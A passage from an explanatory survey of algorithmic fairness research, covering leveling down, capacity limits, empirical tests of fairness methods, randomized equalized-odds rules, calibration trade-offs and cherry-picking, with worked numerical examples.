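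Under a fixed budget, then, B can gain only if A loses. One can still object that the expected number of successful loans falls from 198 to 186, but A's loss is no longer pointless. Lowering A's rate to 20% would still be pointless, because it leaves 120 loans unused. Goethals and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original critique of leveling down with Wachter, say that leveling down in such a setting would mean deliberately leaving resources unused.

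They also proved that when capacity is fixed, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group leads to equality. The argument assumes that a group's harm, such as its share of missed cancers, always falls when more of its members are selected. If one group suffers less harm than another, moving a place from the better-off group to the worse-off one reduces the greatest harm that any group suffers. The decision maker can keep doing this until the harms are equal. The argument fails when places are unlimited, because the worse-off group can get another place without anyone giving one up.

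Chohlas-Wood and colleagues contrast diabetes screening, which the United States could offer to every adult, with vouchers for rides to court. In their simulation, 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents have court dates, a ride costs $5 per mile, and the budget is $10,000. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to get as many people to court as possible produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. A policymaker may reasonably think the more even split is worth 20 missed appearances, each of which can lead to an arrest, but some people will lose a ride as a result.

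The loss from enforcing equality when resources are scarce varies widely. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) finds that this loss, compared with maximizing utility alone, can be unbounded. Goethals and colleagues measured smaller losses on six real datasets, where demographic parity reduced precision by between 0.1 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged over every resource level from 1% to 100%.

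A limit on places may also be an assumption rather than a real constraint. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effects of fairness constraints in Florida, they held the share of defendants detained at 30%, to match the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. A single risk threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. With equal detention rates, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and an equal number of high-risk defendants would go free, increasing violent crime among those released by an estimated 9%. But a court has no detention quota to fill, so it could equalize the rates by releasing more black defendants, without detaining any more white defendants. Holding the total fixed makes the rules easier to compare, but it also makes the extra detentions look necessary.

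Real limits on resources can also change. Goethals and colleagues observe that it is often politically easier to add resources and direct them to a disadvantaged group than to take some away from everyone else. In the running example, 60 more loans would raise B to 40% without taking any loans from A.

### What equal recall can cost in medicine

Diagnosis can usually improve for one group without getting worse for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers could start by changing the least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This would catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary checks, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra scan.

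Eventually the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable, perhaps before the gap has closed. The only way left to close the gap is to change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". The program then misses cancers it used to catch, and no Black patient is any better off.

The running example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose A and B are groups of patients, "qualified" means a patient will develop cancer, and "accepted" means the patient gets follow-up care. Without a constraint, recall is 86% in A and 47% in B, and the program catches 198 of the 282 expected cancers. The most accurate rule with equal recall withdraws follow-up from the 60 members of A with a 0.6 chance of cancer and extends it to about 48 of the 60 members of B with a 0.4 chance. This lowers recall in A to 64% and raises it in B to the same level.

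| Rule | Cancers caught in A | Cancers caught in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 144 | 54 | 198 |
| Most accurate rule with equal recall | 108 | 73 | 181 |
| The same extension in B, with A left alone | 144 | 73 | 217 |

The constraint is meant to protect people with the disease, but it has reduced the number the program finds. This is partly because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Giving missed cancers more weight would lower both thresholds and save more patients. But there would still be an incentive to close any remaining gap partly by withdrawing follow-up from borderline patients in A, because doing so would reduce the weighted accuracy only slightly.

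If the hospital could follow up only a fixed number of patients, the withdrawals in A would free appointments for B, as in the case with 240 loans. Developers therefore need to know whether appointments are limited or whether the only limit comes from the fairness constraint. Setting a minimum recall for every group is another way to help B without requiring any change for A.

### When the optimizer can't find the cheapest route

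The mechanism requires an optimizer that can measure each group's results properly and treat the groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify two situations where this condition doesn't hold, and they think the results are often more worrying than ordinary leveling down.

One reason is failed model selection. Developers usually train several models and choose the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. They need to compare them on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. A large image-recognition model can learn its training examples so thoroughly that it makes almost no mistakes on them. Every group's error rate on those examples is then close to zero, and so are the gaps between groups, so developers cannot tell which model is fairer. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that none of the computer-vision methods they analyzed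 measured error rates on held-out data. These methods reduced inequality, but probably because the models had become worse in general.

The other situation arises when a model is too simple to tell the groups apart. Suppose the lender in the running example must apply one threshold to everybody. It can then reach exact parity only by accepting everyone or accepting no one. Accepting no one is slightly more accurate, so an optimizer that maximizes accuracy will do that, and B will lose even the 60 places it had before.

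Hiding people's group does not have the same effect on a more flexible model. In the running example, everyone at 0.6 belongs to A and everyone at 0.4 belongs to B, so a model that never sees the group can still reach parity at 40% by rejecting people at 0.6 and accepting people at 0.4. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which training produces group-specific thresholds without access to the protected attribute. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that deep networks trained for demographic parity often achieve it through a form of race or gender awareness. The more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover a person's race or gender from the network's internal state. They argue that achieving parity this way is likely unlawful in many situations under American law.

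Ordinary leveling down tends to bring some improvement for the worse-off group, but in the two exceptional situations, a smaller gap is no evidence of that. Suppose the lender with a single threshold is allowed to leave a gap of 20 percentage points. It can raise the threshold and accept only people at 0.9, which lowers A's acceptance rate to 40% and leaves B's at 20%. Or it can lower the threshold and accept everyone at 0.4 or above, which raises B's rate to 40% and leaves A's at 60%. Both rules make the right decision for 462 people, so maximizing accuracy does not favor the rule that helps B.

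## Who gains and who loses when fairness methods are tested?

A test can show whether narrowing a gap helped anyone only if it reports each group's results before and after applying the fairness method. Tests that do this give different results for image recognition and for tabular data, such as census or credit records.

### Image recognition

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as eyeglasses, hats and smiles. They compared people labeled male with everyone else and averaged the results over 13 features. Recall is the share of photographs showing a feature in which the model detects that feature. Each arrow in the table runs from a model without the fairness method to one with it.

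| Method | Recall, better-off group | Recall, worse-off group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving rarer kinds of photographs more weight | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training (predicts group and feature together) | 72.3% → 70.1% | 57.1% → 55.1% | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training (a separate classifier for each group) | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 |
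| Adversarial training (hides the group from the model) | 72.3% → 59.6% | 57.1% → 40.7% | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Adding synthetic photographs to balance the data | 73.9% → 70.4% | 61.3% → 61.3% | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup (penalty computed on blends of the two groups' photographs) | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Five of the seven methods lowered recall in both groups. For the worse-off group, the loss ranged from less than 0.1 points with synthetic photographs to 29 points with FairMixup. Adversarial training widened the gap between the groups. Reweighting raised recall in one group and lowered it in the other, and only domain-independent training raised recall in both. That method also lowered overall accuracy from 91.8% to 91.2%, so it produced more false alarms as well as more detections.

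According to the paper's abstract, existing methods degrade performance "across all groups". This is slightly too strong for recall, since two of the seven methods helped the worse-off group. It is nearly right for accuracy, which all seven methods lowered for whichever group the model served worst. As in the failed model selection described earlier, the gap could narrow because the models had become worse in general.

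### Tabular data

To see what happens when developers follow the standard instructions, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn toolkit's quick-start tutorial on the Adult data, where the task is to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000. In separate runs, they enforced equal selection rates, equal recall and equal true negative rates (the share of unqualified people whom the model rejects). They let the decision tree grow to ten levels instead of four so that it could treat men and women differently.

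In every run, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. Men's rates fell for selection and recall, and women's fell for the true negative rate. Several sample programs in IBM's AI Fairness 360, another toolkit, failed to reduce unfairness even on their own training data. One that worked, based on reweighing, again raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. This run used the German Credit data according to the paper's text, but the Adult data according to the chart's caption.

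Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They applied eight methods to 32 prediction tasks, built from five datasets and four kinds of model, and repeated each combination 20 times. This gave 256 cases for comparing recall with and without a fairness method.

| Change in recall | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rise | 19 cases | 142 cases |
| No significant change | 107 cases | 103 cases |
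| Significant fall | 130 cases | 11 cases |

The worse-off group's recall rose in 55% of cases and fell in only 4%, so the pattern that Zietlow and colleagues found in photographs was rare here. But the better-off group lost recall in about half the cases, sometimes heavily. Reweighing lowered its average recall from 70.4% to 64.6% and raised the worse-off group's from 60.5% to 66.1%. On one task, a method called FairSMOTE cut the better-off group's recall from 53.9% to 18.2%.

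*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) evaluates a method that enforces equalized odds by setting a separate threshold for each group. On four prediction tasks built from US census surveys, the method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population as a whole and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar concludes that the method lowers accuracy for everyone instead of moving harm onto one group.

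The figure of 13.3 points probably overstates the damage. This method maximized balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to qualified and unqualified people, while the comparison model maximized ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group. A careful auditor would also have rejected most of these models, because accuracy stayed within one point of the unconstrained model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex.

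Chen and Tomar disagree partly because they count different things as gains. Chen and colleagues tested an equalized-odds method too, and it raised the worse-off group's recall in 14 of 32 tasks and lowered it in three. It also raised that group's false positive rate in 22 tasks. Chen and colleagues treat this as a possible benefit, since more people get a favorable decision. When accuracy is the measure, each of those extra acceptances is an error. The right view depends on the decision, since an unqualified applicant may be glad to get an interview but worse off with a loan that ends in default.

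### An early warning system at an Ontario college

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of who gains and who loses. It studies a public college in Ontario that uses an early warning system, which is software that predicts which new students are unlikely to finish their program, so advisors can contact them. Colleges usually buy such systems from vendors and cannot inspect or retrain the model, so they can adjust only its predictions.

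The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They tried six fairness methods and measured the results on 42,138 student records they had held back. They don't claim the replica's predictions match the real system's. They expect the general patterns, but not the exact rates, to carry over to other colleges.

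"Positive" in this study means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time. Recall is the share of successful students whom the model predicts to succeed. A group can have high recall and still have a high rate of false positives. Before any adjustment, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men, but it also wrongly predicted success for 56.1% of struggling women and 40.6% of struggling men.

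| Predictions | Recall, women | Recall, men | Struggling women missed | Struggling men missed | Women flagged for help | Men flagged for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 96.6% | 93.1% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 12% | 23% |
| Bias scores | 99.8% | 99.5% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 4% | 9% |
| Equal rates of about 50% | 59.3% | 63.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 51% | 52% |

**Bias scores.** This method gives each prediction a "bias score" and reverses those with the highest scores. The researchers set it to bring the gap in recall within five percentage points. It almost eliminated the gap between men and women and raised recall in both groups by predicting success for nearly all students. The published rates imply that about 3,400 more struggling students in the test data would have gone without a call from an advisor, a harm that recall doesn't measure.

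Equal opportunity ignores false positives, so it allows this, but it did not require it here. The recall gap between women and men started at 3.5 points, which was already within the limit. Only the 42 test students whose gender was unknown fell outside it, a category that combines non-binary students with those who gave no answer. The model had correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 in this group who succeeded. Lowering the threshold for this group alone could have met the limit by changing at most 22 predictions, whereas the method changed 4,842.

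The likely reason is the implementation. According to the paper's appendix, the program estimated a student's gender only from the predicted probability of success, so two students with the same score got the same decision, whatever their gender. The method therefore had the same limitation as the lender with a single threshold, who could reach exact parity only by accepting everyone or no one. For gender, the method accepted nearly everyone.

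For residency, it did the opposite. When the researchers limited the gap between domestic and international students to five points, the method predicted failure for every student. When they relaxed the limit to ten points, it changed just 76 predictions. They attribute the failure to the groups' different base rates, but in their own results a version of another method, described below, met the stricter limit, with gaps of 0.9 points in recall and 3.7 points in false positive rates. Its overall accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was about 84%, almost the same as before.

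The researchers adapted group-balanced conformal prediction so that the model would predict success for about half of each group. This lowered recall by 37 points for women and 30 for men. The paper reports a drop of 30 to 37 points for large groups in general, but in its residency results, recall for international students fell 48 points, from 98.1% to 50.0%.

Struggling students may not benefit even though the model now missed only about 12% of them, because it flagged more students than the college can realistically contact. The researchers consider 8% to 25% of students a realistic share. They estimate that a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students would have to give each advisor about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, and advisors could not tell from a list that long whom to help first.

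The large losses came from the researchers' choice of a 50% rate, which demographic parity did not require either. The unadjusted model predicted success for 82% of students. Equalizing the groups at that rate would have lowered women's rate and raised men's by between five and six points.

**Helping the smallest group.** Two of the remaining methods try to correct predictions in favor of a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When students were grouped by residency, the methods therefore favored international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students it missed from 56.3% to 77.3%. The other, reject option, which reclassifies borderline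 students, widened the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to 21.

The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the gap to about 9 points. The share of struggling international students it missed fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, while the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. The other method changed nothing, because its procedure worked only for a minority group. No fairness constraint requires treating the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so the original failure came from the implementation.

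Even the better rule depends on what counts as an advantage. When more international students are predicted to succeed, fewer have to attend unnecessary meetings, but more of those who need help are missed. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that neither group size nor predicted success settles which group is disadvantaged, and suggest that colleges work this out with students and staff.

The last two methods changed few predictions, and neither produced large gains. The study uses "fairness theatre" for adjustments that bring the figures on a college's dashboard closer together while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The term describes the bias-score result well. The study is weaker evidence about fairness constraints in general, because many of its worst outcomes depended on choices that a developer could have made differently.

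### Results in which no group lost

Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, one of the strongest methods in their test, only to members of the worse-off group. The better-off group's predictions did not change, so that group could not lose. The worse-off group still benefited, and overall accuracy was comparable to when the method was applied to everyone. The share of people who received a favorable decision was about one percentage point higher, which is a minor drawback unless the number of places is fixed.

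Even the ordinary version of MirrorFair raised the worse-off group's recall in 28 of 32 tasks, while the better-off group's recall fell significantly in only 13. In at least 15 tasks, therefore, the worse-off group gained without a significant loss for the better-off group. Those tasks may still include losses too small to detect, but the results show that helping the worse-off group does not inevitably harm the better-off one.

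Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy for both groups in their photographs by using a network to generate realistic new training images. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 94.6% in the better-off group and from 90.1% to 90.4% in the worse-off group. But recall fell from 73.9% to 73.4% in the better-off group and from 61.3% to 58.3% in the worse-off group. Whether either group lost overall depends on whether missing a feature is worse than detecting one that isn't there.

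### Why the gap hides who lost

According to Zietlow and colleagues, most papers on fairness methods report overall accuracy and the size of the gap between groups, and count a method as successful if it narrows the gap with a modest loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this reduces at least two numbers, one for each group, to a single difference. The difference alone does not show which group's number changed, or whether it rose or fell. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that reporting results this way makes it hard to determine how common leveling down is.

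In the photograph results, the penalty on the recall gap narrowed it by 8.8 points but lowered recall by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other. Domain-independent training narrowed the gap by only 5.6 points but raised recall in both groups. Someone comparing only the gaps would be misled into choosing the penalty. Overall accuracy barely reflected the lost recall, falling by only 1.4 points with the penalty. Most photographs don't show any given feature, so a model can miss many of those that do and still be right most of the time.

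*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) has the same limitation. It applied fairness methods to models that analyze reconstructed chest X-rays and brain scans. The gap in recall tended to shrink slightly for chest X-rays, and overall performance was mostly stable, though it deteriorated more on the brain scans. The paper's charts plot changes in the gap and in overall performance, which can look the same whether doctors find more disease in one group of patients or less in the other.

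Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the group for which it performs worst. They warn against using that group's recall alone, because a model can raise it by giving nearly everyone a positive prediction. This happened with the bias-score method in Ontario, where the lowest recall of any gender group rose from 66.7% to 99.5%, but the model missed many more struggling students. A useful report therefore needs to give both false positives and false negatives for every group, before and after the change.

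A test of a fairness method also needs to show how much its results vary by chance. Tomar looked at cases in which a method had narrowed a gap by race or sex, and checked whether the results for combinations of race and sex had become worse. With separate thresholds for equalized odds, they had in 94% of cases. But the same thing happened 55% of the time when Tomar compared two runs of the ordinary model that differed only in their random settings and samples. Among the threshold models accurate enough for an auditor to accept, the rate was 62%, too close to 55% to establish a difference. Results for small groups vary even more by chance. For the Ontario students of unknown gender, the initial recall of 67% has a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 88%.

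## Why can equal error rates require random mistakes?

Equalized odds requires two groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. Giving each group its own threshold can usually equalize one of these rates, but moving a threshold changes both. If the model predicts better for one group, matching both rates may require deliberate mistakes in that group.

### The rates a score can reach

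Lowering a threshold accepts more qualified people and more unqualified ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. The running example has only four scores, so each curve has only a few points.

| Who gets accepted | A: false positive rate | A: recall | B: false positive rate | B: recall |
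|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People at 0.9 | 9% | 64% | 3% | 47% |
| People at 0.6 or above | 27% | 86% | 3% | 47% |
| People at 0.4 or above | 27% | 86% | 23% | 68% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score would reach the top left corner of the graph, where recall is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. A lottery accepts qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, so it falls on the diagonal. The further a group's curve rises above the diagonal, the better the score separates that group's qualified members from the rest.

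Lotteries can also produce error rates between those of two thresholds. If the lender accepts everyone in B at 0.9 and gives people at 0.4 a 50% chance of acceptance, its false positive rate is 13% and its recall is 58%, halfway between two points in the table.

Equal opportunity only requires the two groups to be at the same height on the graph. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group achieves this if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires the groups to be at exactly the same point, and a group can't reach any point above its own curve. The best points that both groups can reach therefore lie on whichever curve is lower.

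In the running example, the two curves cross at a false positive rate of 7% and recall of 52%, which is also the most accurate solution under equalized odds. To reach it, the lender accepts 81% of the people who score 0.9 in A, chosen by lottery, and no one who scores 0.6. In B, it accepts everyone who scores 0.9 and 21% of those who score 0.4, also chosen by lottery. Recall rises from 47% to 52% in B but falls from 86% to 52% in A, and overall accuracy drops from 79% to 73%. But because the curves cross, the lotteries only need to decide between people with the same score, so no one loses a place to someone with a lower score in the same group.

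### When one curve lies below the other

Suppose the model predicts much better for A than for B. It gives each person an "accept" or "reject", with a false positive rate of 10% and recall of 90% in A. The best it can do in B is 20% and 70%. Since the model can't match A's rates in B, equalizing them requires making its predictions for A worse.

Hardt and colleagues do this by ignoring some of the predictions. For each member of A, the decision maker follows the prediction with probability 0.625. Otherwise, it disregards the prediction and accepts the person with probability 0.367. The new rates in A are

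$$\text{false positive rate} = 0.625 \times 0.1 + 0.375 \times 0.367 = 0.2$$

$$\text{recall} = 0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.367 = 0.7$$

These are exactly B's rates. If each group has 1,000 members and half of them are qualified, the expected results are as follows.

| | A before | A after | B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 50 | 100 | 100 |
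| Correct decisions | 900 | 750 | 750 |

The rule now rejects 30% of A's qualified members instead of 10%, and B gains nothing because no decision about its members has changed. The rule also cherry-picks, rejecting some members of A whom the model recommends while accepting others whom the model would turn down. According to *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024), equalized odds always forces some cherry-picking unless the groups' curves intersect.

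Equalized odds requires extra mistakes here, and a lottery is a convenient way to spread them, but they don't strictly have to be random. Favier and Calders cite a theorem that a fixed rule can produce the same rates as any randomized one, provided the population can be divided finely enough. For example, a lender could use applicants' birthdays to decide which predictions to overturn.

All this assumes that the decision maker knows each person's group. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example in which a signal is always right about who is qualified in one group but sometimes wrong in the other. Suppose it is wrong for 10% of people in the second group, and a decision maker who sees only the signal accepts people with probability $p$ after a positive signal and $q$ after a negative one. Recall is $p$ in the first group and $0.9p + 0.1q$ in the second. These are equal only if $p = q$, which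 means ignoring the signal. A decision maker who knew the groups could instead make random errors on 10% of the first group, which is bad for that group but better than discarding all the information.

### What the lottery does to borrowers

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people in four racial groups. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of avoiding a serious default on any account. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people.

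| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues add that this constraint makes lending more conservative, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

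Their rule uses two thresholds per group. Applicants who score above the upper threshold get a loan, those below the lower one don't, and a lottery with fixed odds decides the cases in between. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) examined the rule's effect on individual borrowers in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, though the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants in their own group's lottery band have a 97.2% chance, a probability the rule gives to no white applicant.

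Small and colleagues replaced the fixed odds with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. The applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, depending on the curve. Equalized odds still held almost exactly, and accuracy for white applicants stayed at about 82.4%. This removes the most arbitrary feature of the lottery, but predictions for the better-predicted groups still have to be made less accurate to equalize the error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that random adjustment remains a standard tool for equalizing error rates.

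### Withholding predictions to keep scores calibrated

Courts and hospitals often give the score to a judge or doctor, who then makes the decision. Calibration within each group matters in that case, because if a risk of 60% meant something different for black and white defendants, judges would have a reason to consider race when reading it. Calibrated scores can satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked whether calibrated scores can at least have equal rates of one kind of error across groups.

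They measured errors in the scores themselves, defining the false negative rate as the average amount by which qualified people's scores fall short of 1 and the false positive rate as the average score of unqualified people. To equalize one of these rates, their algorithm picks members of the better-predicted group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration. If the base rate is 56%, about 56% of a random selection will be qualified, so a score of 0.56 is correct for them as a group even though it doesn't distinguish the qualified people from the unqualified ones.

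The share of scores to withhold is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{worse group's rate} - \text{better group's rate}}{\text{better group's rate with every score withheld} - \text{better group's rate}}$$

In the running example, the false negative rate measured this way is 26.4% in A and 42.6% in B. It would be 44% in A if everyone there had a score of 0.56. To raise A's rate to B's, the formula gives (42.6 − 26.4)/(44 − 26.4), or 0.92, so the lender would have to withhold the scores of 92% of the people in A.

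Equal error rates in the scores do not guarantee equal error rates in the decisions. If the lender still accepts everyone above 0.5, it will accept all the members of A whose scores it withheld. Accuracy in A then falls from 80% to 58%, and the gap in actual recall between the groups grows from 38 percentage points to 52. To equalize the false positive rate instead, the lender would have to withhold the scores of 63% of B and replace them with 0.38. It would then reject all of those people, including those who had scored 0.9, and recall in B would fall from 47% to 17%.

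Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method can do better. As long as the scores must stay calibrated and the original models cannot be improved, any method that equalizes the chosen rate produces at least as much error as theirs. They tried it on three prediction tasks:

- **Income.** They equalized false negatives between men and women in the Adult data, so that a recruiter using the predictions would not underestimate women's salaries more than men's. This was possible, but it widened the gap in false positives and increased the overall error.
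- **Heart disease.** They compared middle-aged people with seniors, counting a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' costs were already almost equal, so the method changed little. This was the only task in which they considered it a viable option.
- **Reoffending.** They tried to equalize false positives between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. This turned out to be impossible. Even giving every white defendant the same score, the base rate, would not have made the predictions for white defendants bad enough to match those for black defendants.

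They called their own solution "fundamentally unsatisfactory". It achieves equality only by making predictions worse for randomly chosen members of one group, so two people with identical records can receive very different scores. They thought most practitioners would object to this, especially in health care and criminal justice, and suggested that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. For the COMPAS data, they recommended improving the predictions for black defendants with more data or better variables.

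### Does the loss lead to better predictions?

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by arguing that the loss gives decision makers a reason to improve predictions for the groups they predict poorly. Without a constraint, a company has little to gain from learning to predict well for a small group. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for one group limit how well it can do for everyone.

A variation on the example with 1,000 people in each group shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that B makes up only a tenth of the applicants, and that better data would lower its false positive rate from 20% to 15% and raise its recall from 70% to 80%. Accuracy in B would rise from 75% to 82.5%. Without a constraint, this would improve overall accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. Under equalized odds, A could move up to the same rates, so overall accuracy would improve by 7.5 points, making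 the data worth ten times as much to the company.

But the incentive helps only if better prediction is possible and costs less than the loss it avoids. Hardt and colleagues advise using their adjustment only when investing in better variables and more data is no longer an option. In that situation, the company cannot respond to the incentive, so the losses to members of A do not lead to better predictions.

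The evidence that the incentive works is mostly theoretical. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a job portal that knows which majority candidate is good but cannot tell which minority candidate is. The paper's fairness requirement, which differs from equalized odds, greatly increases what the portal gains by finding out. The paper leaves open whether this holds in general.

*Systemic Fairness* (2023) simulates firms that assess one group more skillfully than another and must close the gap. They can improve their assessment of the protected group, assess the other group less carefully, or do some of both. The paper warns that improvement may be harder to achieve in reality, so firms may choose one of the other two options.

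The choice of fairness measure can also weaken the incentive. Kearns and colleagues' subgroup measure gives more weight to larger subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that if a developer collects more data on a minority, the minority's share of the dataset grows and the same gap counts as a larger violation. This discourages developers from collecting data that would probably improve the model for that minority.

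The case for improving predictions is stronger than the case that a constraint will bring the improvement about. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Lazar Reich (2021) shows that when predictions are uncertain, groups with lower average outcomes often have lower recall, even if the model ignores group membership. She proves that avoiding this requires either accepting disproportionately many members of those groups or predicting more accurately for them than for other groups. She favors gathering more data on those groups, which she calls "affirmative information", and finds that it can widen access to credit.

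The closest real example involves publicity instead of a constraint. An audit published in 2018 found that commercial face-analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions that lowered error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points without raising them for lighter-skinned men. No rule required the companies to equalize error rates, though, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvements. None of this work documents a company improving its predictions because it had to satisfy equalized odds.

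## When does the best-scoring solution pick the worse candidate over the better one?

Equalized odds can force a lender to reject strong applicants at random while accepting weaker ones from the same group. Most constraints equalize only one statistic, and whether they can require this depends on the statistic. Demographic parity and equal opportunity never do, but predictive parity sometimes does, even when the decision maker only wants the highest score.

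### A university that admits women who will drop out

Favier and Calders define cherry-picking by comparing pairs of people from the same group. A rule does not cherry-pick if, for every such pair $x$ and $x'$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) < P(Y=1 \mid x') \;\Rightarrow\; P(\hat{Y}(x')=0 \mid \hat{Y}(x)=1) = 0$$

Under this definition, if the weaker of two candidates in the same group gets in, the stronger one must get in too. Giving a disadvantaged group a lower threshold doesn't count as cherry-picking, because the definition doesn't compare people across groups. Nor does a lottery among people with the same score. Favier and Calders considered a stricter definition that would forbid such lotteries, but no fairness measure could guarantee a solution that satisfies it. Tabular data contain a limited number of combinations of answers, so many people share a score, and places may run out before all of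 them get in.

Their main example is a university whose admissions model has lower precision for men than for women. A larger share of the men it admits drop out, which suggests that it holds women to a stricter standard. The law requires similar precision for both, and the university doesn't want to turn away men, so it has to lower the precision for women. It can lower the threshold for women and admit many who narrowly missed out before, most of them promising. Or it can admit a few women who will almost certainly drop out. The university prefers the second option because it lowers precision quickly and gives the overworked staff fewer new students to teach. It says that it is not to blame if the women fail. Anyone who already thinks that women make worse students will find support in the results, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier.

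This university is acting in bad faith. Favier and Calders asked whether an optimizer with no intentions would make the same choice.

### Dividing people like a cake

The answer uses the mathematics of cake-cutting, which studies how to divide something among parties who value its parts differently. One illustration is farmland, where a good division gives each crop the land where it grows well. A classifier similarly divides a population between two labels, "accept" and "reject". A slice of the population has more value to "accept" when it contains more qualified people, and more value to "reject" when it contains more unqualified people.

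Every rule therefore produces two numbers for each group, the qualified people it accepts ($\rho$) and the unqualified people it rejects ($\eta$). These are some of the possible pairs for group B in the running example.

| Who gets accepted in B | Qualified people accepted ($\rho$) | Unqualified people rejected ($\eta$) |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 186 |
| The 60 people at 0.9 | 54 | 180 |
| The 120 people at 0.4 or above | 78 | 144 |
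| Only the 180 people at 0.2 | 36 | 42 |
| Everyone | 114 | 0 |

If we plot every achievable pair of numbers, the resulting shape has no holes or dents, because a lottery between two rules can give any point on the line between them. Its outer edge consists of threshold rules. Both facts follow from classical theorems on cake-cutting. The rule that accepts only people at 0.2 lies well inside the edge, since accepting everyone at 0.4 or above does better on both numbers.

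Favier and Calders use this shape to describe cherry-picking in Theorem 6. They prove that, apart from exceptions with probability zero, a rule avoids cherry-picking exactly when no other rule would improve the expected values of both $\rho$ and $\eta$ within either group. If a rule accepts someone at 0.2 and rejects someone in the same group at 0.4, swapping them raises both values by 0.2. A rule that leaves no such swap is a threshold rule, and threshold rules are already on the edge of the shape.

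### Three constraints that never require it

The optimizer in these theorems maximizes

$$\mathcal{E} - |F_A - F_B|$$

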